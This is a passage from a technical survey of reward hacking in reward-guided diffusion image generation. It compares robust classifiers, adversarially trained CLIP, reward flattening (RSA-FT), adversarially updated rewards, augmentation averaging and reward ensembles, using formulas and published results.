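Their remedy is the cone projection, which combines the ordinary classifier's gradient, scaled to length 1 and written $v$, with a robust classifier's gradient $w$ for the same target. If the angle between them is at most 30°, the sampler uses $w$. Otherwise it uses the direction within 30° of $v$ that is closest to $w$:

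$$u=\cos 30^\circ\,v+\sin 30^\circ\,\frac{w_\perp}{\|w_\perp\|},\qquad w_\perp=w-\langle w,v\rangle v$$

The sampler rescales the result to a fixed length, as it does every gradient in this method. A small enough step along $u$ always raises the ordinary classifier's confidence, because $u$ is never more than 30° from that classifier's gradient.

In the two-pixel example, let the ordinary gradient be (1, 3) and the robust one (1, 0). The angle between them is 71.6°, so the projection returns a direction 41.6° above the axis, (0.75, 0.66). A unit step in this direction increases the reward by 2.74 and ends 0.66 from the axis, compared with 3.16 and 0.95 for the ordinary gradient. The projection therefore reduces the gain by 13% and the drift by about 30%. A unit step along the robust gradient would eliminate the drift but increase the reward by only 1.

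*Latent Diffusion Counterfactual Explanations* (2023) measured the angle between the two gradients at 100 steps for each of 100 images and found that it exceeded 60° in 97.73% of cases, so the projection is active nearly all the time. When it is active, the direction $u$ takes three quarters of its squared length from the ordinary classifier's gradient and one quarter from the robust one's. The robust quarter still seems to determine most of what appears in the picture, probably because it pushes the same way from step to step, while much of the ordinary part is noise that the denoiser removes.

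*Diffusion-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations* (2023) supports this reading with a test on a classifier with random weights. That classifier's gradients were meaningless, but the robust classifier still guided the images in meaningful directions through the cone. This is a serious flaw for explaining a classifier, since the changes may come from the wrong network, and *Latent Diffusion Counterfactual Explanations* rejects the technique for that reason. Someone who just wants a realistic weevil may not mind, but the method then needs a robust classifier that has already learned what a weevil looks like, and the user could guide with that classifier directly.

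The main experiments by Augustin and colleagues show what the diffusion model contributes but not how much the cone adds, because the guided images in their table and user study used a robust classifier alone. Changing the pixels directly along the robust classifier's gradient, without a diffusion model, gave an average FID of 25.6 at a mean confidence of 0.945. Guided diffusion with the same classifier gave 17.6 at 0.932. The confidences are close enough to make this nearly a matched-reward comparison, although the guided images also differed more from the originals. The 20 participants in the user study found 34.7% of the guided images realistic, compared with 24.6% of the images made without a diffusion model, so most of the guided images still did not look realistic to them.

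### What robustness costs

Santurkar and colleagues generated images with a robust ResNet-50 that labelled only 45% of ImageNet pictures correctly, compared with about 76% for an ordinary ResNet-50. The 45% is a 2019 figure for one network, so it may not reflect how much accuracy robust classifiers lose today.

Tsipras and colleagues prove that on some data a classifier must lose accuracy to become robust. In their example, one feature agrees with the label 95% of the time, and many other features each agree with it slightly more than half the time. Averaging the weak features gives an accuracy above 99%, but an attacker who shifts each of them slightly can make the average point to the wrong label. Any classifier that is 99% accurate on clean data is therefore at most 19% accurate under attack, whereas one that uses only the strong feature is 95% accurate in both cases.

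Losing the weak features partly helps guidance, since a reward gradient that follows them changes thousands of pixels imperceptibly. The loss matters more when the target is subtle. A classifier that has learned to ignore faint cues may be unable to tell two similar species of bird apart, and then it can't guide an image toward one rather than the other. *MAGIC* (2022) uses a classifier trained against a small attack radius, which is said to keep accuracy high while still allowing image synthesis. Kawar and colleagues also chose a small radius, 0.5, but they don't report their classifier's accuracy.

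Adversarial training takes more compute than ordinary training because every attack step needs its own forward and backward pass. With up to seven attack steps, each update takes up to eight passes instead of one. Kawar and colleagues used two A40 graphics cards to make 240,000 updates on 128 images each, which is about 24 times through ImageNet and as many as 246 million image passes. Tsipras and colleagues add that robust training may need more data. Sampling takes no extra compute, because the robust classifier has the same architecture as the ordinary one, though the cone projection has to run two classifiers at every step.

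The method is also less convenient, because an ordinary ready-made network cannot serve as the reward model. Users need a robust one trained for the same target. The experiments above cover only classifiers with fixed lists of classes, and Kawar and colleagues left CLIP, which has no such list, to future work.

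## Making text-to-image reward models robust

Text-to-image guidance usually needs a reward model that can score any image against any sentence, such as CLIP or a preference scorer. These models are harder to train adversarially than classifiers. CLIP learned from 400 million captioned images, and preference scorers need human judgements, which are expensive to collect.

### Adversarial training for CLIP

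CLIP scores an image against a caption by the cosine similarity between the outputs of its image encoder and text encoder. *CLIPAG* (Ganz and Elad, 2023) fine-tunes the image encoder adversarially and keeps the text encoder fixed. The attack takes five gradient steps to reduce an image's similarity to its own caption, keeping the total change within an L2 norm of 1.5. The image encoder then learns to match the altered image to its own caption rather than to the others in the batch.

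CLIP's input here has 150,528 numbers, so a change of length 1.5 alters each by about 0.004, or one brightness level out of 255. Ganz and Elad kept the attack small because they wanted better gradients rather than security against attackers, and they feared that a strong attack would erase much of the encoder's original training.

They tested the result, also called CLIPAG, by replacing CLIP with it in programs that use CLIP's gradients. One of these, CLIPDraw, uses no generative model and draws by adjusting curves to raise the similarity CLIP computes between the drawing and a prompt. They made 100 drawings from 100 prompts and had a different, larger CLIP model pick the prompt that best fitted each drawing.

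| Reward model | Random augmentations | Correct prompt picked |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | No | 1% |
| CLIPAG | No | 32% |
| CLIP | Yes | 70% |
| CLIPAG | Yes | 72% |

Without augmentations, another network picked the right prompt for only 1% of ordinary CLIP's drawings, which is no better than chance. The augmentations, which average the gradient over randomly altered copies of the picture, helped much more than adversarial training did. With them, CLIPAG's lead over CLIP depended on which model judged the drawings. A second CLIP model picked the right prompt for 52% of CLIPAG's drawings and 31% of CLIP's.

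Ganz and Elad also generated pictures with CLIPAG alone, by optimizing the pixels for 1,000 steps with augmentations. The FID against ordinary photographs was 42.3, worse than the 12.2 of GLIDE, a diffusion model. The pictures were often cartoonish, and some contained words from the prompt, such as an attempt at "fiesta". Adversarial training shouldn't be expected to prevent these words, because it only teaches the network to ignore small changes, and a written word is a large, visible change that it is reasonable for CLIP to associate with the caption.

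### Training CLIP on its own fakes

A later version, CLIP-JEM, also learns from the unrealistic pictures that its own gradients produce (Ganz and Elad, 2024, *Text-to-Image Generation Via Energy-Based CLIP*). Each training iteration starts from random pixels and follows the network's gradient towards a caption for 50 steps. Training then lowers the similarity between these generated images and their captions while keeping it high for real photographs. CLIP-JEM keeps the adversarial training but doubles the attack radius to 3.

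The table compares networks of the same design that made 30,000 pictures by changing pixels directly. An ordinary CLIP model measured the pictures' similarity to the prompt.

| Training | Random augmentations | FID | Similarity to prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial only | No | 82.0 | 30.3 |
| Adversarial only | Yes | 47.6 | 33.4 |
| Adversarial and own fakes | No | 26.7 | 31.7 |

Adversarial training alone gave the network meaningful gradients but did not make the pictures realistic. Training on the fakes lowered FID by 21 points compared with using augmentations, but it also lowered similarity by 1.7 points. Training on fakes may be less necessary for guidance, because the diffusion model already favours realistic pictures.

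Ganz and Elad also attacked the scores directly, using random noise, unedited pictures, and versions of those pictures that an editing program had changed to match a text. The attack changed each pixel by at most 2/255, lowering the scores of the edited versions and raising those of the originals and the noise.

| Pictures | CLIP | CLIP, attacked | CLIP-JEM | CLIP-JEM, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
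| Edited to match the text | 0.303 | 0.205 | 0.202 | 0.195 |
| Not edited | 0.274 | 0.355 | 0.181 | 0.187 |
| Random noise | 0.203 | 0.304 | 0.091 | 0.096 |

After the attack, ordinary CLIP scored random noise as highly as it had scored the genuine edits, but CLIP-JEM still ranked the three groups correctly.

Neither paper reports how much ordinary accuracy CLIP lost, for example on classifying photographs. The last table gives a rough hint. The gap between edited and unedited pictures is 29% of the gap between edited pictures and noise for ordinary CLIP, and 18% for CLIP-JEM. The robust network is better at rejecting noise but, relative to that, responds less to whether a realistic picture fits the text. This would be expected if adversarial training removed sensitivity to subtle cues, though three averages can't establish it.

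### Flattening the reward without retraining

Kim and Sim (2026), in *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models*, consider it impractical to train a preference scorer to be as robust as a robust classifier, because that would take a more expressive network and more labelled data. Their method, RSA-FT, leaves the reward model unchanged and changes where its gradient is computed. RSA-FT uses this gradient to fine-tune the generator's weights, not for guidance.

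They start from an analogy with adversarial attacks, because a generator trained on a reward model can learn to make tiny, score-raising changes itself. Kim and Sim expect this to happen where the reward is sharp, meaning that it changes a lot when the picture changes a little. They therefore replace the reward $r(x)$ with the lowest reward within a distance $\rho$ of the picture, which one gradient step approximates:

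$$\tilde r(x)=\min_{\|\delta\|<\rho} r(x+\delta)\;\approx\; r\!\left(x-\rho\,\frac{\nabla r(x)}{\|\nabla r(x)\|}\right)$$

A high score that disappears when the picture changes slightly then no longer counts. Each training step runs as follows.

1. The generator makes a picture, and backpropagation gives the reward's gradient with respect to both the picture and the generator's weights.
2. The method computes a small change to the picture and a small change to the weights, each in the direction that lowers the reward fastest.
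3. The generator makes the picture again with the changed weights, and the method adds the change to the picture.
4. The reward model scores the result, and the gradient of that score updates the original weights.

Each update generates the picture twice, so it should take about twice the compute of ordinary reward fine-tuning.

The weight change comes from sharpness-aware minimisation, a training technique that looks for weights whose close neighbours also perform well. Kim and Sim use it as another way to define closeness between pictures, treating two pictures as neighbours if slightly different weights would produce them. A change in pixel space can be any pattern, whereas a change in the weights only reaches pictures that some nearby generator can make. The weight change therefore plausibly tests the reward against more realistic variations, which would explain why it and the pixel change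 complement each other.

To test the link between sharpness and hacking, they fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 on HPSv2 and tracked the reward's sharpness during training. Sharpness correlated at −0.80 with PickScore and −0.67 with ImageReward, neither of which was used in training. This is weak evidence that sharpness causes hacking, since both could grow as training continues without one causing the other.

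Flattening also can't remove a steady slope. In the two-pixel example, the reward gradient is (1, 3) everywhere. The lowest reward within a distance $\rho$ is $r(x)-\rho\sqrt{10}$, whose gradient is still (1, 3). Adversarial training would have reduced the vertical part of this gradient, because it changes the network. RSA-FT can only remove bumps about as narrow as $\rho$.

The radius that worked best was 0.01. If this is the L2 norm of the perturbation to a 512×512 image, each of the 786,432 pixel values changes by about 0.00001, which is hundreds of times less than one brightness level. A network is usually close to linear over such a short distance, so the flattened gradient should hardly differ from the original. Either the code scales the perturbation differently, or perturbing the image helps for some reason other than the one Kim and Sim give.

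### What RSA-FT gained

Kim and Sim added RSA-FT to four existing fine-tuning algorithms, which differ mainly in which sampling steps the gradient passes through. All runs trained on HPSv2. The table gives average scores on the HPSv2 test prompts, including those for two of the algorithms, AlignProp and DRTune.

| Base model | Fine-tuning | HPSv2.1 (trained on) | PickScore | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
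| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | None | 23.57 | 20.55 | −0.069 |
| | AlignProp | 24.93 | 20.21 | 0.032 |
| | AlignProp with RSA-FT | 32.02 | 21.53 | 0.528 |
| SDXL | None | 28.92 | 22.56 | 0.921 |
| | DRTune | 32.36 | 22.78 | 1.095 |
| | DRTune with RSA-FT | 33.74 | 22.94 | 1.208 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | None | 30.48 | 22.40 | 1.123 |
| | DRTune | 31.31 | 22.33 | 1.162 |
| | DRTune with RSA-FT | 31.86 | 22.41 | 1.212 |

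Ordinary fine-tuning showed mild signs of reward hacking in two of the three cases: the training reward rose while PickScore fell below its starting value. RSA-FT reversed both falls, though on Stable Diffusion 3 it only returned PickScore to its starting value. On FLUX.1-dev, it raised DRTune's PickScore from 22.59 to 22.67.

RSA-FT raised the training score in every comparison, as Hwang and Sung did by projecting the noise gradient. This makes the results harder to interpret, because RSA-FT seems to make the training itself work better, and there is no comparison at equal reward. AlignProp gained most, but it had barely improved the training reward on its own. ReFL, another of the four algorithms, scored 34.95, 21.96 and 0.794 on Stable Diffusion 1.5 without RSA-FT, beating AlignProp with RSA-FT on all three measures. The choice of algorithm therefore mattered more than flattening the reward.

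The ablations on Stable Diffusion 1.5 support using both perturbations. AlignProp's training score reached 30.98 with the picture perturbation alone, 31.56 with the weight perturbation alone, and 32.02 with both. The effects were smaller with DRTune, where either perturbation alone lowered PickScore from 21.91 to 21.83 and both together gave 21.92. Kim and Sim chose the two radii using scores on the test prompts, which probably inflates the results slightly.

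Kim and Sim used FID to measure how far fine-tuning moved the pictures from those of the unmodified model, but they didn't compare the pictures with real photographs. RSA-FT cut this FID from 76.4 to 48.7 with ReFL but raised it from 88.8 to 92.9 with DRTune. They also asked 17 people to compare pictures, but they present the preferences only in a chart and call the study too small for definitive conclusions.

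### Rewards that keep training against the generator

RSA-FT's reward model never changes, so a generator that finds a lasting flaw can keep exploiting it. Mao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *The Image as Its Own Reward*, update the reward model during training so that it can learn to give lower scores to pictures that exploit its flaws. Their method, Adv-GRPO, fine-tunes Stable Diffusion 3 by reinforcement learning. The generator makes 16 pictures for a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the update makes the pictures with above-average scores more likely. The update uses only the scores, not the reward model's gradient with respect to the picture.

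With PickScore as the reward, the method compares the average score of the generated pictures with that of high-quality reference pictures. If the generated pictures score higher, it treats this as a sign of reward hacking and trains the last two layers of PickScore's image encoder to tell the two sets apart, with the reference pictures as the good examples. The references came from Qwen-Image, another image generator, so the reward model learns to give higher scores to pictures that resemble Qwen-Image's output rather than photographs.

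The baseline, Flow-GRPO, uses the same kind of reinforcement learning with a fixed reward model. Flow-GRPO raised the original model's PickScore from 21.70 to 22.82, and Adv-GRPO raised it to 22.78, so updating the reward model reduced the gain by about 4%. Adding a KL penalty to Flow-GRPO, which keeps each update small, reduced the gain by almost nine tenths, to a score of 21.84.

Twelve experts compared images from 100 prompts for each pair of methods, and preferred Adv-GRPO's image quality to Flow-GRPO's 70.0% of the time. Because the two methods had almost the same PickScore, this is the strongest evidence in this section that making a reward model harder to exploit improves the images. Adv-GRPO didn't remove reward hacking entirely. Mao and colleagues report that optimising PickScore still tended to reduce image quality, although people preferred Adv-GRPO to the original model on aesthetics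 (72.6%).

Mao and colleagues also used a reward for legible text, which checks whether a text-recognition program can read the requested words. This reward is a fixed rule, so instead of updating it, they combined it with the CLIP similarity between each generated picture and a reference picture. Both methods raised text accuracy from 0.58 to 0.91, and the experts preferred Adv-GRPO's aesthetics 85.3% of the time. Because the text reward was fixed, this result doesn't show the effect of updating a reward model.

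In a third version, the reward comes from DINOv2, a general-purpose vision network whose weights stay fixed. A small classifier on top learns to tell reference pictures from generated ones. In 72.4% of comparisons, people preferred the aesthetics of the resulting pictures to the original model's. PickScore rose only from 21.70 to 21.90, though, because this reward measures resemblance to the references and includes no preference score. This version is useful for improving pictures generally, but not for safely raising a particular reward.

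### What carries over to guidance during sampling

RSA-FT and Adv-GRPO both fine-tune the generator. They average their updates over many pictures, so adversarial patterns that work on only one picture should partly cancel out. Guidance works on one picture at a time, so it probably depends more on good gradients.

The picture perturbation in RSA-FT would be easy to try in guidance, though Kim and Sim did not test it. The sampler would compute the reward gradient at the clean-image estimate, move the estimate slightly against it, and guide with the gradient at the new point. This would take one more pass through the reward model and no training. The weight perturbation has no obvious equivalent in guidance, which doesn't train any weights.

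The updated reward model in Adv-GRPO is a less promising source of guidance. Its training improved its rankings of images but didn't directly improve its gradients, and as with ordinary classifiers, good rankings don't guarantee useful gradients. It also learned to give lower scores to one generator's images, which may not share the flaws that guidance introduces. A version for guidance would have to train on guided images.

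Ganz and Elad's experiment with CLIP-JEM is the most direct test of a robust text-to-image reward model during sampling. They used text prompts to steer diffusion models trained on ImageNet without labels, with 25 sampling steps. They used MPGD's shortcut without the projection, so the reward model's gradient had to be usable as it was.

The published examples show guided pictures next to unguided ones from the same starting noise. Ganz and Elad present them as evidence that CLIP-JEM can make a model without text input follow prompts, and the pictures support this. But the experiment has no comparison with ordinary CLIP guidance, and they report no FID, reward or human ratings for the guided pictures. The diffusion model also used perturbed-attention guidance, a separate technique that greatly improves pictures made without labels, so some of the realism came from that. The experiment therefore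 shows that a robust CLIP model can guide sampling, but not whether it reduces reward hacking or how much reward is lost.

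## Random augmentations and ensembles of reward models

Adversarial training requires a new reward model for each kind of target. A user who has only ordinary reward models can instead, without any further training, average gradients over altered copies of the image or over several models. The average keeps what the gradients share and partly cancels the parts that raise the score for only one copy or one model.

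Shen and colleagues studied averaging over randomly augmented copies of an image. In their indigo-bird experiment, guidance with an ordinary classifier reached a low loss even though the image contained no indigo bird.

### What averaging over noise guarantees

Shen and colleagues attribute the better gradients of classifiers trained on noisy images to smoothness. Take a loss $\ell$ whose size never exceeds $C$, and average it over Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$:

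$$\hat\ell(x)=\mathbb{E}_\epsilon\big[\ell(x+\sigma\epsilon)\big]$$

The slope of this average in a direction $u$ of length 1 is $\frac1\sigma\mathbb{E}[\ell(x+\sigma\epsilon)\,(u\cdot\epsilon)]$. The loss is at most $C$ in size, and $u\cdot\epsilon$ is a single standard Gaussian number, whose average size is $\sqrt{2/\pi}\approx0.80$. The slope is therefore at most

$$C\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi\sigma^2}}$$

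however jagged the original loss is. With $C=1$, the bound is 0.8 at $\sigma=1$, 8 at $\sigma=0.1$ and 80 at $\sigma=0.01$, so the guarantee weakens as the image becomes clearer.

Even the bound of 0.8 doesn't rule out reward hacking through invisible patterns at any noise level. At that slope, a change of length 1.25 could move the loss by 1. Spread evenly over a 256×256 colour image, such a change alters each colour value by about 0.003, or a third of one brightness level. Like RSA-FT's flattening, averaging over noise leaves a steady slope unchanged, because the noise raises the reward as often as it lowers it.

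The theorem doesn't quite describe a classifier trained on noisy images either. It bounds the average of one fixed loss over many noisy copies of an image, whereas guidance with such a classifier uses the gradient at a single noisy image. It also assumes a bounded loss, but cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, has no upper limit. The theorem is more useful as a reason to try averaging than as an explanation of why noisy classifiers work.

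### Averaging over augmentations

The baseline LGD-MC averages over ten copies of the clean-image estimate with Gaussian noise added, but Shen and colleagues expect a good average to need an impractically large number. They add that the copies are unlikely to resemble the clean images that could have produced $x_t$. Noise of standard deviation 0.1 moves a 256×256 image by about 44 units in a random direction, so every copy is the same estimate with static added.

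They instead use random augmentations, such as shifts, resizing, colour changes and cutouts (which blank out part of the picture). Let $\mathcal T$ be the set of augmentations, $f$ the guiding network and $y$ the target. Each step runs as follows.

1. The sampler takes its ordinary denoising step and computes the clean-image estimate $\hat x_0$.
2. It makes an altered copy $T(\hat x_0)$ for each augmentation $T$.
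3. It computes the loss on every copy and averages the gradients:

$$g_t=\frac{1}{|\mathcal T|}\sum_{T\in\mathcal T}\nabla_{x_t}\,\ell\big(f(T(\hat x_0)),\,y\big)$$

4. It subtracts $g_t$, multiplied by a step size, from the denoised image.

Averaging gradients over random augmentations can work better than averaging over noise, as a checkerboard pattern shows. Suppose the reward rises at a constant rate as a pattern of alternating light and dark pixels gets stronger. Shifting the image by one pixel swaps light and dark, so the shifted copy's gradient is the negative of the original's, and the two cancel. Gaussian noise would leave the gradient unchanged. A gradient that brightens a patch 50 pixels wide hardly changes under the same shift, so it survives averaging. But a gradient that adds a texture the reward model scores highly at any position and size also survives.

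Shen and colleagues also prove a smoothness bound for augmentations, but the proof assumes that an augmentation adds a random vector with a smooth density over all of pixel space. Shifts and cutouts do not satisfy this assumption, and the average of ten jagged functions can still be jagged, so the case for augmentations rests on the experiments.

People who steered image generators with CLIP had already used the same method, scoring many random crops of the picture and averaging the gradients. Augmentations also made the largest difference in Ganz and Elad's drawing test.

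Random augmentations add little compute when the reward model is small compared with the diffusion network. When CLIP-B/16, a fairly small version of CLIP, guided an ImageNet diffusion model, one sampling step took 0.541 seconds without augmentations, 0.571 with ten and 0.625 with thirty. Shen and colleagues used ten, which adds about 6% to the time per step. A large preference scorer would add more.

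### Testing the images with a robust classifier

In the most direct test of the augmentations, Shen and colleagues guided diffusion with an ordinary ResNet-50, then measured the loss of the finished images on both that network and an adversarially trained ResNet-50. Each loss is averaged over 1,000 images, and a lower loss means a better match to the target class.

| Images | Loss on ordinary ResNet-50 | Loss on robust ResNet-50 |
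|---|---|---|
| Guided by ordinary ResNet-50 | 5.91 | 6.17 |
| The same, with augmentations | 5.91 | 5.98 |
| Guided by robust ResNet-50 | 5.93 | 5.93 |
| Real photographs | 5.91 | 5.93 |

Without augmentations, the guided images matched real photographs on the guiding network but were 0.24 worse on the robust one. Augmentations cut this gap by about four fifths, to 0.05. The loss on the guiding network was the same with and without augmentations, so this is close to a matched-reward comparison.

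The losses are oddly high, since a classifier that is confident and correct normally has a loss near 0. They would make sense if the code applied softmax twice. A network certain of the right class among 1,000 would then have a loss of $\ln(e+999)-1=5.91$, and one certain of a wrong class would have 6.91. On this reading, the robust classifier gave the target class an average probability of about 74% without augmentations, 93% with them and 98% for real photographs. The 98% seems high for a robust classifier, so this conversion from losses to probabilities is tentative. If it is right, 5.91 is the lowest possible loss, and we can't tell from the guiding network's losses whether one set of images pushed it harder than the other.

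### Faces, text prompts and motion

In the main image experiments, Shen and colleagues combined augmentations with the Polyak step size, which multiplies the gradient $g_t$ by $\|\epsilon_\theta\|/\|g_t\|^2$, so the update is longer when the gradient is small and shorter when it is large. They added both to FreeDoM and guided a portrait model towards 1,000 segmentation maps (layouts of hair, skin and other regions), 1,000 sketches and 1,000 text descriptions. Distance is how far the result is from the target, and lower is better for both measures.

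| Method | Maps: distance | Maps: FID | Sketches: distance | Sketches: FID | Text: distance | Text: FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LGD-MC | 2088.5 | 38.99 | 49.46 | 54.47 | 11.84 | 41.74 |
| MPGD-Z | 1976.0 | 39.81 | 37.23 | 54.18 | 10.78 | 42.45 |
| FreeDoM | 1657.0 | 38.65 | 34.21 | 52.18 | 11.17 | 46.13 |
| FreeDoM with both changes | 1575.7 | 33.31 | 30.41 | 41.26 | 10.72 | 41.25 |

Combining augmentations with the Polyak step did best on every measure, but the table doesn't show how much each change contributed. A different test isolates the Polyak step for segmentation maps, but only for distance. With 100 sampling steps, the Polyak step alone reached a distance of 1504, which was 153 lower than FreeDoM's, and adding augmentations seems to have raised it by 72. This is the clearest sign of how much augmentations reduce the reward. Shen and colleagues don't give an FID for the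 Polyak step alone, so we can't tell how much realism the augmentations added in exchange.

Part of that drop may be specific to layouts. The published algorithm compares a shifted copy of the image with an unshifted target map, so even a portrait that matches the map exactly has a positive loss after a shift. The average then favours rough matches over exact ones. Shifting the map along with the image would avoid this. Some of the lost 72 points may also have been reward hacking, because the distance comes from the same segmentation network that supplied the guidance.

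In a test with text prompts on an ImageNet diffusion model without labels, CLIP-B/16 guided the images and a larger model, CLIP-L/14, measured how well they matched the prompts. The combination scored 27.7, against 25.9 for FreeDoM, 25.1 for MPGD-Z and 24.3 for LGD-MC. Measuring with a different model guards against patterns that fool only the guiding one, but two CLIP models may share flaws. Shen and colleagues thought the combination improved the objects that FreeDoM sometimes misshaped, but they reported no FID for this test. None of the methods followed prompts about position, such as a cat to the left of a dog.

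The motion experiments show the effect of the step size without augmentations. A diffusion model generated sequences of human joint positions, and the guidance loss was a formula that penalised missing a target location or hitting an obstacle. Shen and colleagues left out the augmentations because this loss had no neural network for the guidance to exploit. Over 30 motions for the prompt "jogging", their method's average squared distance to the target was 2.93, compared with 34.95 for FreeDoM and 6.12 for LGD-MC. For walking backwards, its obstacle loss was 1.32, compared with about 6.5 for both baselines. Some of the improvement on images therefore probably comes from the step size too.

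MPGD could not be compared on this task because its gradient does not pass through the denoiser. The target loss depends only on the final frame, so without the denoiser's Jacobian to carry the correction to earlier frames, the gradient changes only the final frame.

### Averaging over several reward models

An ensemble is a set of models whose outputs, or here gradients, are combined. In the two-pixel example, each model's gradient has a tangent part of 1, which reflects what the models have all learned. It also has a normal part of size 3, which is an error. Suppose that the errors average to zero across possible models. If any two models' errors have correlation $\rho$, the typical error of the average of $N$ gradients is

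$$3\sqrt{\frac{1+(N-1)\rho}{N}}$$

while the tangent part stays at 1.

| Models | Error, independent | Error, correlation 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | 1.73 | 2.45 |
| 9 | 1 | 2.24 |
| 100 | 0.30 | 2.13 |

Averaging nine independent models cuts the error from 3 to 1. A unit step along the averaged gradient then moves 0.71 along the data manifold and 0.71 off it, compared with 0.32 and 0.95 for one model. If the models' errors have a correlation of 0.5, averaging nine models cuts the error only to 2.24, and the step moves 0.41 along the manifold and 0.91 off it. Adding more models hardly helps, because the error can't fall below $3\sqrt{0.5}=2.12$, the part of the error that all the models share.

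How well an ensemble works therefore depends on where the errors come from. In the theorem by Melamed and colleagues, the normal part of a network's gradient is left over from its random initial weights. This part should be independent across networks trained from different random weights, so averaging should reduce it well. Preference scorers fine-tuned from the same pretrained network start from the same weights and could share most of it. Flaws that come from the training data, such as a shared preference for vivid colours, are even harder to average away.

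Averaging a reward model's scores over ten augmented copies of an image amounts to averaging an ensemble of ten models with identical weights. The models' errors are independent only to the extent that the augmentations scramble them, as the one-pixel shift did with the checkerboard. Averaging separately trained networks could also cancel errors that remain under every augmentation, so the two kinds of averaging should complement each other.

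### Using disagreement during fine-tuning

The most relevant results for image generation come from fine-tuning by reinforcement learning. *GARDO* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2025) optimises one reward and uses two other scorers only to detect suspicious images. A standard defence against reward hacking is a KL penalty for moving away from a reference model, but applying it to every image slows learning. GARDO applies the penalty only where the reward looks untrustworthy.

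To find those images, GARDO compares win rates within a batch. If $w$ is the share of the batch that an image beats on a given score, its uncertainty is

$$U(x)=w\big(\tilde R(x)\big)-\frac1K\sum_{n=1}^{K}w\big(\hat R_n(x)\big)$$

where $\tilde R$ is the reward being optimised and $\hat R_1,\dots,\hat R_K$ are the other scorers. He, Ye and colleagues used the Aesthetic Score and ImageReward, so $K=2$. For example, an image that beats 95% of the batch on the optimised reward but only 20% and 30% on the other two has an uncertainty of 0.95 − 0.25 = 0.70. Win rates avoid the problem that different scorers use different scales. The penalty applies to roughly the 10% of images with the highest uncertainty.

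They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 3.5 on two rewards, one for legible text and one for placing the requested objects correctly (GenEval). They did not train on PickScore or HPSv3, which are two preference scorers. Diversity is the average distance between the features of images made for the same prompt.

| Reward | Training | Target score | PickScore | HPSv3 | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
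| Text | None | 0.58 | 22.40 | 9.70 | 21.84 |
| | No penalty | 0.93 | 21.82 | 8.11 | 18.15 |
| | Penalty on every image | 0.86 | 22.45 | 9.89 | 21.32 |
| | GARDO | 0.92 | 22.41 | 9.75 | 21.60 |
| Objects | None | 0.63 | 22.40 | 9.70 | 21.84 |
| | No penalty | 0.95 | 21.92 | 6.73 | 15.60 |
| | Penalty on every image | 0.81 | 22.50 | 10.17 | 21.73 |
| | GARDO | 0.95 | 22.34 | 9.27 | 24.95 |

GARDO reached almost the same target scores as training without a penalty, and it avoided most of the damage to the other scores. Penalising every image lost about a fifth of the gain in target score on text and over two fifths on objects. On objects, GARDO's PickScore and HPSv3 ended below the original model's, so some hacking probably remained. On text, training for 1,400 steps instead of 600 raised the target score to 0.96 but lowered HPSv3 to 9.51, so GARDO seems to have delayed some hacking.

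It is unclear how much of this comes from the disagreement signal, because GARDO also resets the reference model during training and gives extra weight to good images that differ from the others. Leaving out the extra weight lowered HPSv3 to 9.22 on text and 8.61 on objects. No run used the disagreement signal alone. No run penalised a random 10% of images either, which would show whether it matters which images are penalised.

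The signal also differs somewhat from disagreement within an ensemble. Members of an ensemble estimate the same quantity, so when they disagree, at least one is wrong. A text reader and an aesthetic scorer measure different things, so they would score a plain sign with perfectly legible letters differently without either being wrong. The signal also misses any image that all three scorers overrate. He, Ye and colleagues list the Aesthetic Score and ImageReward among their unseen measures, but their method used both to choose which images to penalize, so PickScore and HPSv3 are fairer tests.

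He, Ye and colleagues also trained on a weighted sum of the three scores, and the text score rose much more slowly. *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* (2026) found that training on several rewards weakened and delayed reward hacking but did not eliminate it.

### Ensembles during sampling

Nobody seems to have published a direct test of whether an ensemble of reward models reduces hacking in guided sampling. *Refining Alignment Framework for Diffusion Models with Intermediate-Step Preference Ranking* (2025) suggests that ensembles might reduce hacking in diffusion models fine-tuned on a reward, but this is only a hope based on results with language models.

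The closest evidence comes from Huang and colleagues, who used a mixture of preference scorers and CLIP. The mixture still often led to reward hacking when the gradient skipped the Jacobian, so mixing several scorers was not enough by itself. But they compared ways of computing the gradient and did not test the mixture against a single scorer, so it may still have helped.

*Are we really tilting?* (2026) keeps a single reward model but estimates the guidance from eight clean images that fit the current noisy one. This targets the error from scoring one average picture, which remains even with a perfect reward model. In tests on FLUX.1-dev, another method, damped guidance, limited reward hacking at least as well with an eighth of the compute per step. When the reward measured blueness, ordinary guidance gave a flat blue image without the requested artist and candles, while damped guidance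 kept both. An ensemble of blueness measures would not have helped, since every one of them would score the flat image higher.

Testing ensembles directly would probably take little compute, and many ImageNet classifiers with different designs and random starting weights are publicly available. Researchers could guide with one, three or nine of them and evaluate the images with a robust classifier, as Shen and colleagues did. They would adjust the guidance strength so that the guiding classifiers' average confidence was the same each time. If each classifier took as long as one augmented copy in Shen and colleagues' timings, nine would make a sampling step about 5% slower. Researchers could also measure the correlation between the classifiers' gradients at the same clean-image estimates to learn in advance how much averaging could achieve.

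## Reward hacking by realistic images

A guidance method that sampled the reward-tilted distribution exactly would still lead to on-manifold hacking, because it would favour realistic images that the reward model overrates. A small example shows how this can make guided images worse than unguided ones.

### Tilting towards an overrated image

Suppose a diffusion model produces three kinds of realistic image for a prompt. Most are ordinary photographs, some are well composed, and a few are very vivid but leave out part of what the prompt asked for. As in the earlier example of on-manifold hacking, the reward model overrates vivid colours, so it scores the vivid images highest. True quality is the rating out of 10 that the user would give.

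| Kind of image | Share without guidance | Reward | True quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.90 | 0 | 5 |
| Well composed | 0.09 | 1 | 8 |
| Vivid, ignores the prompt | 0.01 | 2 | 2 |

Tilting multiplies each share by $\exp(\lambda\times\text{reward})$ and rescales the results to sum to 1. At $\lambda=3$, the multipliers are 1, 20.1 and 403.4, so the shares are in the ratio 0.90 to 1.81 to 4.03.

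| λ | Ordinary | Well composed | Vivid | Mean reward | Mean quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 9% | 1% | 0.11 | 5.24 |
| 1 | 74% | 20% | 6% | 0.32 | 5.42 |
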